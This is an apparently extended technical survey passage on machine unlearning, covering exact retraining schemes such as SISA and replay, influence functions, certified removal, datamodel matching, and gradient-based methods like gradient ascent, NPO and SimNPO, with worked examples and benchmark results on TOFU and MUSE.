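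An optional step tunes the whole router on public documents that resemble each owner's data. A developer who used this step would have to repeat it after an owner withdrew their data, because the withdrawn data helped determine which documents were chosen.

Another approach keeps SISA's checkpoints and drops the shards. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) trained single models while recording the order of the data, the random seeds and the learning rates. After a deletion request, the system goes back to the last checkpoint before the deleted text first appeared and replays the recorded run with blanks in place of that text. In models of up to 2.8 billion weights, the result was bit-for-bit identical to a separate run in which the deleted text had no effect on training. The replay doesn't need the deleted text, so the company can erase it first.

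Exactness means matching the weights from one particular training run. When Abdullah X removed the deleted examples and closed the gaps, training produced different weights than it did with the gaps left blank, even though the remaining data was the same. Either result is valid, but a developer has to specify which one is the reference.

Computing time is a bigger problem. The replay has to start from the earliest deleted item, so if m items are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the developer has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training on average. That is half the training for one item and 95% for 20. In the largest experiment, which removed a random 5% of the data, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The method could cover pretraining if the developer had recorded everything from the start, but the experiments continued the training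 of existing models, on one graphics processor.

### Cheaper methods without the guarantee

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use old checkpoints without replaying the training. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, takes a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set and fine-tunes it on the forget set alone. The change in the weights is an estimate of what the forget set does to a model, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the final model:

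new weights = final weights − α × (fine-tuned checkpoint − checkpoint)

The developer chooses α by experiment and can add a similar term that strengthens material from the retain set. The compute required depends on the size of the forget set, so removing a few documents takes little. The unlearning is approximate and has no proved bound. The estimate describes the forget set's effect on an earlier model, which may differ from its effect in the actual run.

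Model State Arithmetic had good results on one benchmark, RESTOR, and mixed results on another. In RESTOR, a model is trained on false statements about well-known people and other subjects, and unlearning should restore what it knew before. A Llama model not trained on the false statements answered 64.8% of the questions correctly. Training on those statements lowered this to 44.3%, and Model State Arithmetic raised it back to 64.0%. The best competing method reached 49.2%.

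On TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues removed 20 of the 200 authors from a 7-billion-weight model and asked GPT-4o to judge the answers about them. In 84% of cases, the new answer was no longer closest to the true one. But it was closest to the retrained reference's answer in only 42% of cases, whereas a perfect method would score about 99%. The model had forgotten most of the facts but did not behave like one that had never learned them. Using a much older checkpoint, from 3.5 trillion tokens before the forget set, reduced the 42% to 31% and also damaged answers about the authors the model was supposed to remember.

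The method therefore depends on having a checkpoint saved reasonably close to when the model trained on the deleted data. The tests covered fine-tuning and continued pretraining, where such a checkpoint is easy to find, but not the removal of a page seen in the middle of the original pretraining.

A developer with no old checkpoints can still retrain part of a model, usually by keeping most of the layers, resetting the last few, and training those again on the retain set. This takes less compute than full retraining and needs no preparation. But the kept layers were trained on the woman's page and may still encode her address, so the result is approximate, generally with no bound on the error. S³T can switch off layers and remain exact only because its developer controlled from the start which data trained each layer.

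### Requests that respond to the model

The proof that SISA is exact assumes that deletion requests are independent of how the data was split into shards. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, showed that the guarantee can fail if people decide whether to delete their data after seeing what the model does.

Their simplest example has two copies of every record and three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right answer for records in its shard and a blank for the rest. The system answers by majority vote, so it gets a record right only if the two copies landed in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. If everyone whose record the system gets right then asks for deletion, every remaining record has both copies in one shard. Two of the three models return a blank for each of these records, so the system gets them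 all wrong. Retraining from scratch would split the remaining data again at random and get about two-thirds right, so the distribution of models after deletion is far from the one retraining would produce.

Gupta and colleagues also tested image classifiers, rather than lookup tables, on three standard datasets. They published the model from each shard and guessed which shard an image was in by seeing which model was most confident about it. Then they deleted only the images they had guessed were in one half of the shards. With full retraining, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the others half the time, but SISA's results differed from that clearly enough to show that the guarantee had failed.

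No remaining model was trained on the deleted images, so in that sense they are still gone from the weights. But the way the remaining data are spread over the shards still carries a trace of which records people deleted. This matters less to the woman than her address would, but it means the unlearning is not exact.

Such requests are likely to be common, since people often ask for deletion because of something a model said about them. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that requests will depend on people's social circles and that users may coordinate. It also gives a reason to allow requests that respond to the model. In one example, a company processes all its requests together and publishes the final weights, and the new model then repeats one man's personal details. He could not have known that other people's deletions would expose him, and with the weights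 already published, it is too late for him to request deletion.

Gupta and colleagues proved that adding noise to the system's answers, so that they reveal little about the random split, restores a form of the guarantee, but they say the bounds are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings. In the image experiments, modest noise during training defeated their attack with a small loss of accuracy. Full retraining avoids the problem if it makes a new random split each time.

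### Comparing the old model with the new one

Exact unlearning's guarantee covers only the new model. Someone may still have the old one, particularly if the company published its weights. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the deleted text an attacker could recover from the new model, the old model, and the two together.

The researchers fine-tuned two language models on three sets of text, then applied exact unlearning to a tenth of each set by going back to the pretrained models and fine-tuning them on the rest. They assumed the attacker already knew the first half of each deleted passage. The table gives the share of passages whose second half the attacker recovered word for word.

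| Text | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The attacker can recover almost nothing from the new model alone, so exact unlearning worked as intended. For the Llama model, most of the danger comes from the old version, which the attacker could have used anyway. For Phi-1.5, though, releasing the new version to honour the deletion request more than doubled how much deleted text the attacker could recover from two of the three sets.

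An attacker needs the weights or the next-token probabilities of both versions of the model. A company that keeps its weights private and returns only text is therefore less exposed to this attack. A company that publishes its weights cannot recall the old copies, and full retraining would leave it equally exposed. Wu and colleagues recommend that tests of unlearning allow for an attacker who kept the earlier model.

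## Data attribution: estimating what the model would be without the data

Selective retraining depends on shards, checkpoints or logs that a developer set up before training. Data attribution starts from a finished model and estimates how it would differ if its developer had left certain examples out of the training data. With an accurate estimate, the developer could adjust the weights to match and skip retraining.

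### Influence functions

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to find which data points most affect a result. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. Suppose the loss on each training example has a multiplier, normally 1. Reducing the multiplier for the woman's page to 0 is the same as deleting the page. An influence function calculates how fast the trained weights change as the multiplier drops slightly below 1. If we assume that rate stays constant down to 0, we can estimate what the weights would be without the page.

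Let θ be the trained weights and g the gradient of the loss on her page at those weights. The estimate is

weights without the page ≈ θ + H⁻¹g

H is the Hessian of the total loss, a table with an entry for every pair of weights that gives how fast the slope in one weight changes as the other moves. It measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the trained weights. At the end of training, the page's pull on the weights balances the pull of all the other examples. Deleting the page upsets that balance, and the weights have to shift to restore it. They shift farther in directions where the loss is flatter. Multiplying the page's pull by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, converts it into a distance.

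For a model with p weights and n training examples, computing and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. With 7 billion weights, the Hessian has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up about 98 million terabytes at two bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid building it by using software that can multiply one example's Hessian by a list of numbers in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Repeating this many times gives a good approximation to H⁻¹g.

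They tested the estimates by removing one training image at a time. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 weights, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the changes after retraining. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86. The network's loss did not curve upward in every direction, so they had to add a constant to the Hessian before inverting it. They also retrained the network from its existing weights, so the 0.86 correlation does not show how close the estimate comes to a model retrained from scratch.

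### Where the error comes from

A model with a single weight, θ, is enough to show what influence functions get wrong. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². The total loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 10. Without the 30, the mean would be 5.

At θ = 10, the gradient of the loss on the 30 is 10 − 30 = −20. Each number contributes 1 to the second derivative, so H = 5. The influence estimate is

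10 + (−20)/5 = 6

A Newton step uses the Hessian of the retained data instead. It fits a parabola to the slope and curvature of the retained loss at the current weights, then jumps to the bottom of that parabola. Only four numbers remain, so H = 4 and the step gives

10 + (−20)/4 = 5

The influence estimate is wrong because it still counts the curvature that the 30 contributed. Koh and Liang's derivation omits the correction for this, which is reasonable for a tiny change in the multiplier but not for a change from 1 to 0. When we remove k of n numbers from a mean, the influence estimate is only 1 − k/n times the true change. The shortfall is negligible when we remove one number in a million, but it is 10% when we remove a tenth of the data.

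Influence functions can greatly underestimate the effect of removing even a single example from a model with many weights, because that example may supply most of the curvature of the loss in some direction. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that they often underestimate the effect of removals when a model has about as many or more weights than training examples. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found the same tendency when removing groups of examples, although the estimates still correlated with the true effects.

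Rubinstein and Hopkins correct each example's estimate by dividing it by 1 − h, where h measures the example's own share of the curvature. Here h is 1/5, so the estimated shift of −4 becomes −5, the exact value. With several deletions, the method corrects the error only partly. If we drop 8 and 30, the true mean is 4, the influence estimate is 6.4 and the rescaled estimate is 5.5. In tests that removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples from five datasets of images, sound and email, the rescaled estimates stayed close to the results of retraining, while the shifts estimated by ordinary influence were typically too small.

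The Newton step was exact only because this loss has the same curvature everywhere, which most losses do not. Suppose a one-weight spam filter is trained on 10 emails, 8 of them spam, and gives the next email an 80% chance of being spam. Its weight is the log-odds, ln 4. If we delete four of the spam emails, the correct figure is 67%. The influence estimate gives 71% and the Newton step 63%. The Newton step is closer but overshoots, because the curvature increases as the weight moves.

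Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the two errors grow for logistic regression, a common linear classifier, on idealised data. When the weights far outnumber the deleted examples, the Newton step is much more accurate. With 100 times as many weights as deletions, its error is very roughly a tenth of the influence function's. Their proof requires the number of training examples to be much larger than the square of the number of weights, which is far from true of large neural networks. They also explain that people rarely use Newton steps at scale because each request needs a new inverse Hessian, while an influence function can reuse the same one for every request.

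### Certified removal

Even a small error can reveal what a developer deleted. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model with a separate weight for each training example. Retraining without one of the examples would leave its weight at exactly zero. An approximate method might leave it at 0.001, and anyone who sees that value can tell that the example was in the training data.

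Their method takes a Newton step and hides the remaining error with noise that the developer must add during the original training. Before training, the developer draws a random list of numbers b, one for each weight, and adds the term b·w to the loss, where w is the list of weights. This tilts the loss slightly in a random direction. After a deletion request, the developer takes a Newton step towards the new minimum and narrowly misses it, leaving a small gradient u. The resulting weights are the exact minimum for a slightly different tilt, b − u. If b varies widely enough compared with u, the tilts b and b − u are almost equally likely, so someone who does not know b can hardly tell a missed step from a different tilt. The (ε, δ) bound against the retrained reference follows.

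Each deletion adds to the leftover gradient, so the developer keeps a running total and retrains from scratch when it reaches a limit. For logistic regression, one deletion adds at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights and n is the number of training examples. A stronger penalty or more noise allows more deletions before retraining but makes the model less accurate. On handwritten digits, a bound computed from the actual data was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case formula, which allowed far more deletions before retraining.

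The proof requires a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, and the penalty ensures that there is exactly one minimum. The proof also requires a limit on the gradient from any one example, so that no example can have moved the weights very far, and a limit on how fast the curvature changes, which keeps the Newton step close to its target. For the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, the curvature never changes, so the Newton step reaches its target exactly and the method needs no noise.

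Deep networks break these assumptions. Their losses have many minima, so a Newton step may move towards a different minimum from the one retraining would have reached. The loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions, so the inverse Hessian may not exist or the step may go uphill. Training often stops before the gradients balance, so the step doesn't start from a minimum. Nobody has useful bounds on the gradients and curvature of a model with billions of weights.

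Guo and colleagues avoided most of this by using a deep network to turn images or text into features, then applying certified removal only to a linear classifier trained on those features. The table shows their timings.

| Task | Source of the features | Time to remove data | Time to retrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, 3 or 8 | none (linear model only) | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
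| Photographs of scenes | network trained on public images | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Film reviews | language model trained on public text | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| Photographed house numbers | network trained with differential privacy | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

On the scene photographs, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% in a version that could handle over 10,000 deletions before retraining, which may be acceptable for a classifier. But, as with the exact methods for fine-tuning data, the guarantee does not cover the public data used for pretraining.

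Some examples were much harder to remove than others, with oddly shaped digits needing the largest changes to the weights and typical digits the smallest. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) proves a related result, that the calculation is easy if the unlearned model predicts the removed data well. Removing one page about Paris should therefore be easier than removing the woman's address. The paper's new algorithm improves on earlier guarantees, but its fast rates are proved only for linear models.

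### Guarantees for neural networks

Much of the recent theory still assumes convexity. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) makes this assumption, as do all the earlier theoretical papers on certified unlearning that it cites. It leaves open whether its assumptions hold for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Other researchers have extended Newton steps to neural networks by adding a penalty that makes the loss convex near the trained weights. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines how the guarantees of certified unlearning fail when the forget set is not a random sample of the training data, as is likely with real requests.

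Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumptions about the loss in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, and their method doesn't use the Hessian. In the main version, the developer first scales down the weights if the square root of the sum of their squares is above a limit C₀. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the retain set, capping the size of each gradient and adding random noise to every weight at each step. After enough steps, the noise hides which weights the process started from. The developer can then fine-tune normally on the retain set without weakening the guarantee.

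The guarantee compares the result with a model trained without the forget set and then put through the same noisy steps. That model never saw the woman's page, so the comparison protects her privacy, but the model may be less accurate than the ordinary reference, which is retrained without the noisy steps.

The noise is a problem for large models. The simplest method adds it all at once. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation of about 9.7 × C₀, although all the weights together, treated as one vector, have a length of at most C₀. In a network with 20,000 weights, the noise vector is about 1,400 times as long as that limit. With 7 billion weights, it is over 800,000 times as long. Spreading the noise over many steps greatly reduces the amount needed, but Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that having many weights remains a problem.

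The proof works for any original training procedure, so the same bound must hold if the noisy steps start from random weights instead of the trained ones. At ε = 1, any outcome that is almost certain when starting from the trained weights must have at least about a 37% chance when starting from random ones. The method therefore has to hide most of what the model learned from the retain set along with what it learned from the forget set.

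Koloskova and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from a network with 20,000 weights. Accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps. Normal fine-tuning then restored it, and after about one epoch (one pass through the data) the network overtook a model retrained from scratch. They take the quick recovery as a sign that some useful information survived.

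The method took 3 or 4 epochs to reach 30% accuracy, compared with 6 for retraining, and 23 or 24 epochs to reach 50%, compared with 30. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, and the relative saving shrank as the target rose. Starting from a larger network pretrained on public images gave better accuracy but smaller savings. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. Training with differential privacy never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 epochs, even with a far weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

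*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) builds on this method by adding noise to one block of weights at a time, which is meant to limit the loss of accuracy. Its guarantee still doesn't require convexity, so a developer can have a proved bound for a neural network. But the tests are on image classifiers, the models demonstrated so far are much smaller than language models, and the savings over retraining can be slight.

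### Datamodel matching

Another approach uses attribution to predict the retrained reference's outputs, then fine-tunes the existing model to produce them. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues developed it in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) to solve what they call the "missing targets" problem. Gradient ascent raises the loss on a forget example, but nobody knows how high the loss would be in the retrained reference. The increase needed ranges from none to large depending on the example, so no single stopping point is right for all of them.

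Georgiev and colleagues first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model forget if the target outputs were already known. They retrained reference models without the forget set and recorded their outputs, then fine-tuned the original model to match these on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. Fine-tuning brought the model's predictions close to those of the references with under 5% of the compute of full retraining, while retraining from scratch needed over 60% to do as well on the forget set. The fine-tuned model also behaved correctly on most images outside the sample, which could be as small as 4% of the training data.

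Of course, a developer who already had a retrained reference would not need to unlearn anything. Georgiev and colleagues therefore replaced its outputs with predictions from datamodels. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts a model's output on one image from the list of examples in its training set. Each training example i has a coefficient βᵢ, its estimated contribution to that output. To predict the output without the forget set F, the developer subtracts its coefficients from the current output:

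predicted output = current output − Σ βᵢ, summed over the examples in F

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog a score of 5 for "dog". The photograph itself has a coefficient of 2, and two similar photographs have coefficients of 1.5 and 1. If all three are in the forget set, the target is 0.5. If only the first is in the forget set, the target is 3, because the similar photographs would still help the model recognise the dog.

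Georgiev and colleagues tried leaving out those contributions from similar images and using only each image's effect on itself, which is essentially its memorisation score. This worked for random forget sets, whose images were largely unrelated, but did noticeably worse for groups of related images.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on a 17-class subset of ImageNet, with forget sets ranging from 10 images to several hundred. Some sets were random, and others were groups such as dogs facing the same way. They produced 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained references and recorded each one's margin on an image, meaning how strongly it favours the correct class over the others. They then compared the two sets of margins using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A score of 0 means the distributions are identical. If both sets follow bell curves of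 equal width and their averages are one standard deviation apart, the score is 0.5.

Datamodel matching came close to full retraining on this measure and beat all the gradient-based methods tested, several of which often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. The unlearned model also kept its accuracy. Its largest remaining differences from the retrained model were on some retain-set images, perhaps because fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting to them. These results are strong, but they concern only outputs, and the method has no proven bound on what the weights still encode.

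To fit the datamodels for their main results, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of the data, which takes about as much compute as 10,000 full trainings. They found that 1,000 models, equivalent to about 500 full trainings, were enough for effective unlearning. If each deletion then takes 5% of a full training, the method uses less compute than retraining for each request only after more than 500 separate requests. They leave the initial compute out of their comparisons because a developer fits the datamodels only once. However, they tested only one deletion at a time and warn that the datamodels may need recalibrating after many.

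TRAK, an attribution method that approximates influence functions, used a thousandth of the compute that full datamodels needed. The results were worse than with full datamodels but still better than those of the gradient-based methods. But Georgiev and colleagues say that even the most efficient attribution methods take at least about as much compute as training the original model.

The method would be much harder to apply to language models, because it predicts the score for every class separately and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position in a text. Georgiev and colleagues say that language modelling would need further techniques.

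Their smallest experiment helps explain why fine-tuning on the retain set alone often fails. They trained a linear model with 400 weights on 100 examples and tried to remove five. Less than 0.01% of the required change was in directions that the retained examples could affect, so without a penalty on large weights, fine-tuning on those examples could hardly have moved the model towards the retrained reference. Adding gradient ascent on the five examples quickly moved the model in the right direction at first, but it then overshot and kept going. With the correct targets, the model reached the reference and stayed there.

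### Attribution as a guide for fine-tuning

Researchers working on language models have mostly borrowed parts of these methods without their guarantees. *SOUL* (2024) replaces the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, with one based on Sophia, which estimates the curvature for each weight separately and moves further where the loss is flatter. For a 7-billion-weight model, that means 7 billion curvature estimates instead of 4.9 × 10¹⁹. Each update resembles a rough influence step, and the method takes many.

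*SOUL* reports better forgetting than ordinary optimisers while preserving utility, including on TOFU's invented authors. But it changes only the optimiser and keeps the training objectives of existing fine-tuning methods, so a developer still doesn't know what loss a model retrained without the data would have on each forget example.

*GUARD* (Niu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution to set how strongly each example is forgotten. It scores how closely each forget example is aligned with the retain set, which takes little compute, and reduces the example's weight in the unlearning objective exponentially as the score rises. This gives the least weight to the examples whose removal would most damage what the model should keep. If a score of 0 gives a weight of 1 and the decay rate is 1, a score of 2 gives a weight of about 0.14.

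Niu and colleagues combined this with negative preference optimisation, a more restrained variant of gradient ascent, and compared it with RMU, which alters a model's internal activations. Their method reduced the damage to the retain set by 33.8% measured by word overlap and by 53.1% measured by the probability of the original text. It also retained 16% more knowledge on the news part of the MUSE benchmark. The two methods have different objectives, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the attribution scores. The weighting could also backfire for the woman if her page closely resembled other people's contact pages, because the method would then give the least weight to the text she wants removed.

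*Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) applies the same idea to individual tokens. In the sentence "She lives at 12 Elm Street", most of the private information is in the last three words. The method hides the nouns in the question and measures how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. If the probability of "Elm" falls from 0.9 to 0.001, its score is 6.8, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.45 for "She" scores 0.1. After rescaling, the method combines this score with a smaller contribution from the model's uncertainty at each token. The developer can then unlearn only the highest-scoring tokens or give them more weight.

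Wu and Zhou added this to four existing methods and tested it on three language models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They report consistent improvements in both forgetting and utility on TOFU and WMDP. Their theoretical explanation assumes that the unimportant tokens contribute nothing useful to forgetting on average, which is close to what they are trying to explain. Their scores measure how an answer depends on the words in the question, not on the training data. The scores can help a developer target the updates, but they do not estimate what the model would have said if it had never seen the woman's page.

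## Gradient-based methods: pushing the model away from the forget set

Most unlearning methods for language models need no shards, saved checkpoints or attribution scores. The developer fine-tunes the finished model on a loss with two parts, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write in this general form:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at producing the forget set, or better at producing something else in its place. The retain loss falls as the model does better on the retain set, or on a sample of it. The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts, and when λ = 0 only the forget loss is minimized.

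Ideally, the forget loss would be lowest when the model behaved like the retrained reference. The developer doesn't have that reference, so each method substitutes a target that is easier to specify, such as a probability of zero or the words "I don't know". The methods differ mainly in which target they use and in what, if anything, keeps the model from overshooting it.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Minimizing this reversed loss raises the ordinary loss on the text to be forgotten, so the method is called gradient ascent. If the text is "She lives at 12 Elm Street", each step makes every token less likely given the words before it.

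Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tried this on GPT-Neo, a family of open language models with up to 2.7 billion weights. They chose 32 passages of 200 tokens that the models had memorised, and stopped the ascent once a model predicted the passages no better than average text it had never seen. In the largest model, the share of tokens predicted correctly fell from 93.4% to 31.0%, while average accuracy on nine standard tests fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. In the smallest model, with 125 million weights, average accuracy fell further, from 43.4% to 39.9%, and the score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6.

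The damage also depended on how much text they removed and what kind. Forgetting 128 passages at once did substantial harm at every model size, but forgetting them in four batches of 32 did almost no harm. Removing eight passages at a time from the 1.3-billion-weight model lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points for Enron emails and 4.5 points for patent texts. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, found that performance decays rapidly when the forget set resembles the model's other training data. Unusual examples take more steps to forget but allow a better trade-off between forgetting and performance.

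One of Jang and colleagues' examples is a page of publishers' addresses. Before unlearning, the model could reproduce the rest of the page when given its opening. Afterwards it reproduced about 3% of it, and its continuation included "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome." The addresses are gone from this output, but a model never trained on the page would presumably have continued with something more like a list of addresses.

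### Why ascent destroys the model

Ordinary training slows down as the model gets better at predicting the correct token. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, training pushes its score up with a force proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99.

Ascent applies the same force in the opposite direction, so the force grows as the probability falls. If "Elm" starts with a probability of 0.9, the force is 0.1. At a probability of 0.001, the force is 0.999, and it stays close to 1 after that, even though there is almost nothing left to forget. The loss has no maximum at which ascent would stop. It is 6.9 at a probability of 0.001, 13.8 at one in a million and 20.7 at one in a billion.

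These updates change weights that the model also uses for everything else. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a passage where "Hello. My name is" is followed by "Harry". Penalising "Harry" there mostly teaches the model to misunderstand "my name is". A model can predict most words in a novel from a general command of English, without knowing the plot, so gradient ascent on the whole text also degrades its English.

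In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that had learned TOFU's 200 invented authors. The model's utility soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Forget quality, TOFU's statistical test of whether the unlearned model resembles the retrained reference, improved briefly and then collapsed too, because a model that produces gibberish doesn't resemble the reference.

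Stopping early can avoid the collapse, as in Jang and colleagues' experiments, but the right moment is hard to find. When Zhang and colleagues removed 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically, and they found no clear pattern in the best stopping time across tasks. Jang and colleagues stop at the average for unseen text, which is a reasonable guess at the missing target but sets the same level for every page.

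### Adding a retain term

Two retain losses are common. Gradient difference combines ascent on the forget set, which lowers the probability of the woman's address, with ordinary training on the retain set, which raises the probability of text the developer wants to keep. A KL penalty instead uses KL divergence to penalize changes in the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set, relative to the original model's.

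For example, the original model might give "France" a 70% probability of being the next word at one point in a retained document about Paris. Gradient difference pushes this towards 100%. The KL penalty holds it at 70% and also preserves how the model divides the remaining 30% among other words. The penalty is zero at the start and takes effect only once the model has drifted.

Neither addition puts an upper limit on the forget loss. With λ = 1, a step that raises the loss on the forget set by 100 and the loss on the retain set by 50 still improves the combined objective, and training can keep making such steps. Fan and colleagues tested gradient difference on the MUSE benchmark, which measures how well a model forgets news articles or books. The model's score for knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 67.0 to 0.1 on the books and from 54.3 to 28.2 on the news.

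In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the damage during unlearning by comparing the direction of each update with the gradient of the loss on retained text. Every forget loss they tested harmed performance on that text to some extent. Gradient difference's retain term reduced the harm, and the KL penalty reduced it more.

### Negative preference optimisation

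Zhang and colleagues wanted a forget loss that would ease off by itself. They adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train chatbots on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For any answer, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. It starts at 1, and it is 0.01 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely. DPO's loss for a pair is

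−(1/b) × log σ(b × log r(preferred) − b × log r(rejected))

Here b is a positive hyperparameter, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one.

A forget set contains only answers to reject. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the preferred answer and double the loss, which gives negative preference optimisation (NPO):

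NPO loss = −(2/b) × log σ(−b × log r) = (2/b) × log(1 + r^b)

Since r^b is never negative, this loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the loss that ascent minimises can fall forever. Differentiating the last expression gives

(2/b) × b × r^b/(1 + r^b) × gradient of log r

The two b's outside the powers cancel. The original model's probability is a constant, so the gradient of log r is the same as the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the gradient that ascent uses. We are left with

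NPO gradient = 2r^b/(1 + r^b) × ascent gradient

The loss is doubled so that the multiplier starts at 1, which makes NPO's first step the same as ascent's. The multiplier then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, which slows the ascent. How fast it shrinks depends on b.

| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Weight at b = 0.01 | Weight at b = 0.1 | Weight at b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
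| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | practically 0 |

A fall of 10 in an answer's natural log-probability makes the answer about 22,000 times less likely. For a 20-token answer, each token only has to become about 1.65 times less likely on average. As b approaches 0, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues analyzed both methods in a simple case, logistic regression with at least as many weights as forget examples and with examples that have little in common. They proved that the model's distance from the original grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 therefore takes the model about ten times as far under ascent, while under NPO it adds only about as much distance as going from 100 to 1,000. The model still keeps moving away from the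 original under NPO, and the theorem doesn't cover language models.

The experiments on TOFU support the same conclusion for a real language model. Zhang and colleagues count a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they tried to remove 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed this threshold. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed it while keeping most of the model's utility. The resulting model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, in much the same style as the correct answers, and still answered other questions correctly.

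The brake depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, which may have little to do with how far it should fall. A model retrained without one page about Paris would predict that page about as well as before, so the correct value of r is close to 1, where NPO pushes hardest. The probability of the woman's address should fall a lot, but the loss doesn't specify how far.

### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues also found that NPO gives the same initial weight to text the model has strongly memorised and text it has barely memorised, because r starts at 1 for every example. During the first steps, it behaves like gradient ascent and can already do a lot of damage. In their TOFU tests, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers, 0.58 on the shorter half, and nearly zero on a set of strongly memorised answers.

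Their method, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and looks at the average probability of each token. For an answer of n tokens with total probability p, let q = p^(1/n). In the usual version, the weight on the ascent gradient becomes

(1/n) × 2q^b/(1 + q^b)

With b = 4 and two answers of equal length, the second factor is 0.79 for an answer with an average token probability of 0.9 and 0.0002 for one with an average of 0.1. SimNPO therefore gives the less likely answer almost no weight from the first step, whereas NPO would start both at 1. Dividing by n keeps long answers from dominating merely because their gradients add up over more tokens.

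When 5% of TOFU's fictional authors were to be forgotten, SimNPO achieved a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO. Utility was 0.58 with SimNPO and 0.57 with NPO, compared with 0.62 for both the original model and the retrained reference. The result on the news part of MUSE was less clear-cut.

| Model | Forgotten text reproduced | Questions on forgotten text | Questions on retained text |
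| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |

After unlearning with SimNPO, the model reproduced far less of the forgotten text than the retrained reference did, but it answered more questions about that text and fewer about the text it was supposed to keep. A loss that lowers the probability of exact sentences could well suppress the wording too much and the facts too little, since a model can state a fact in many other ways.

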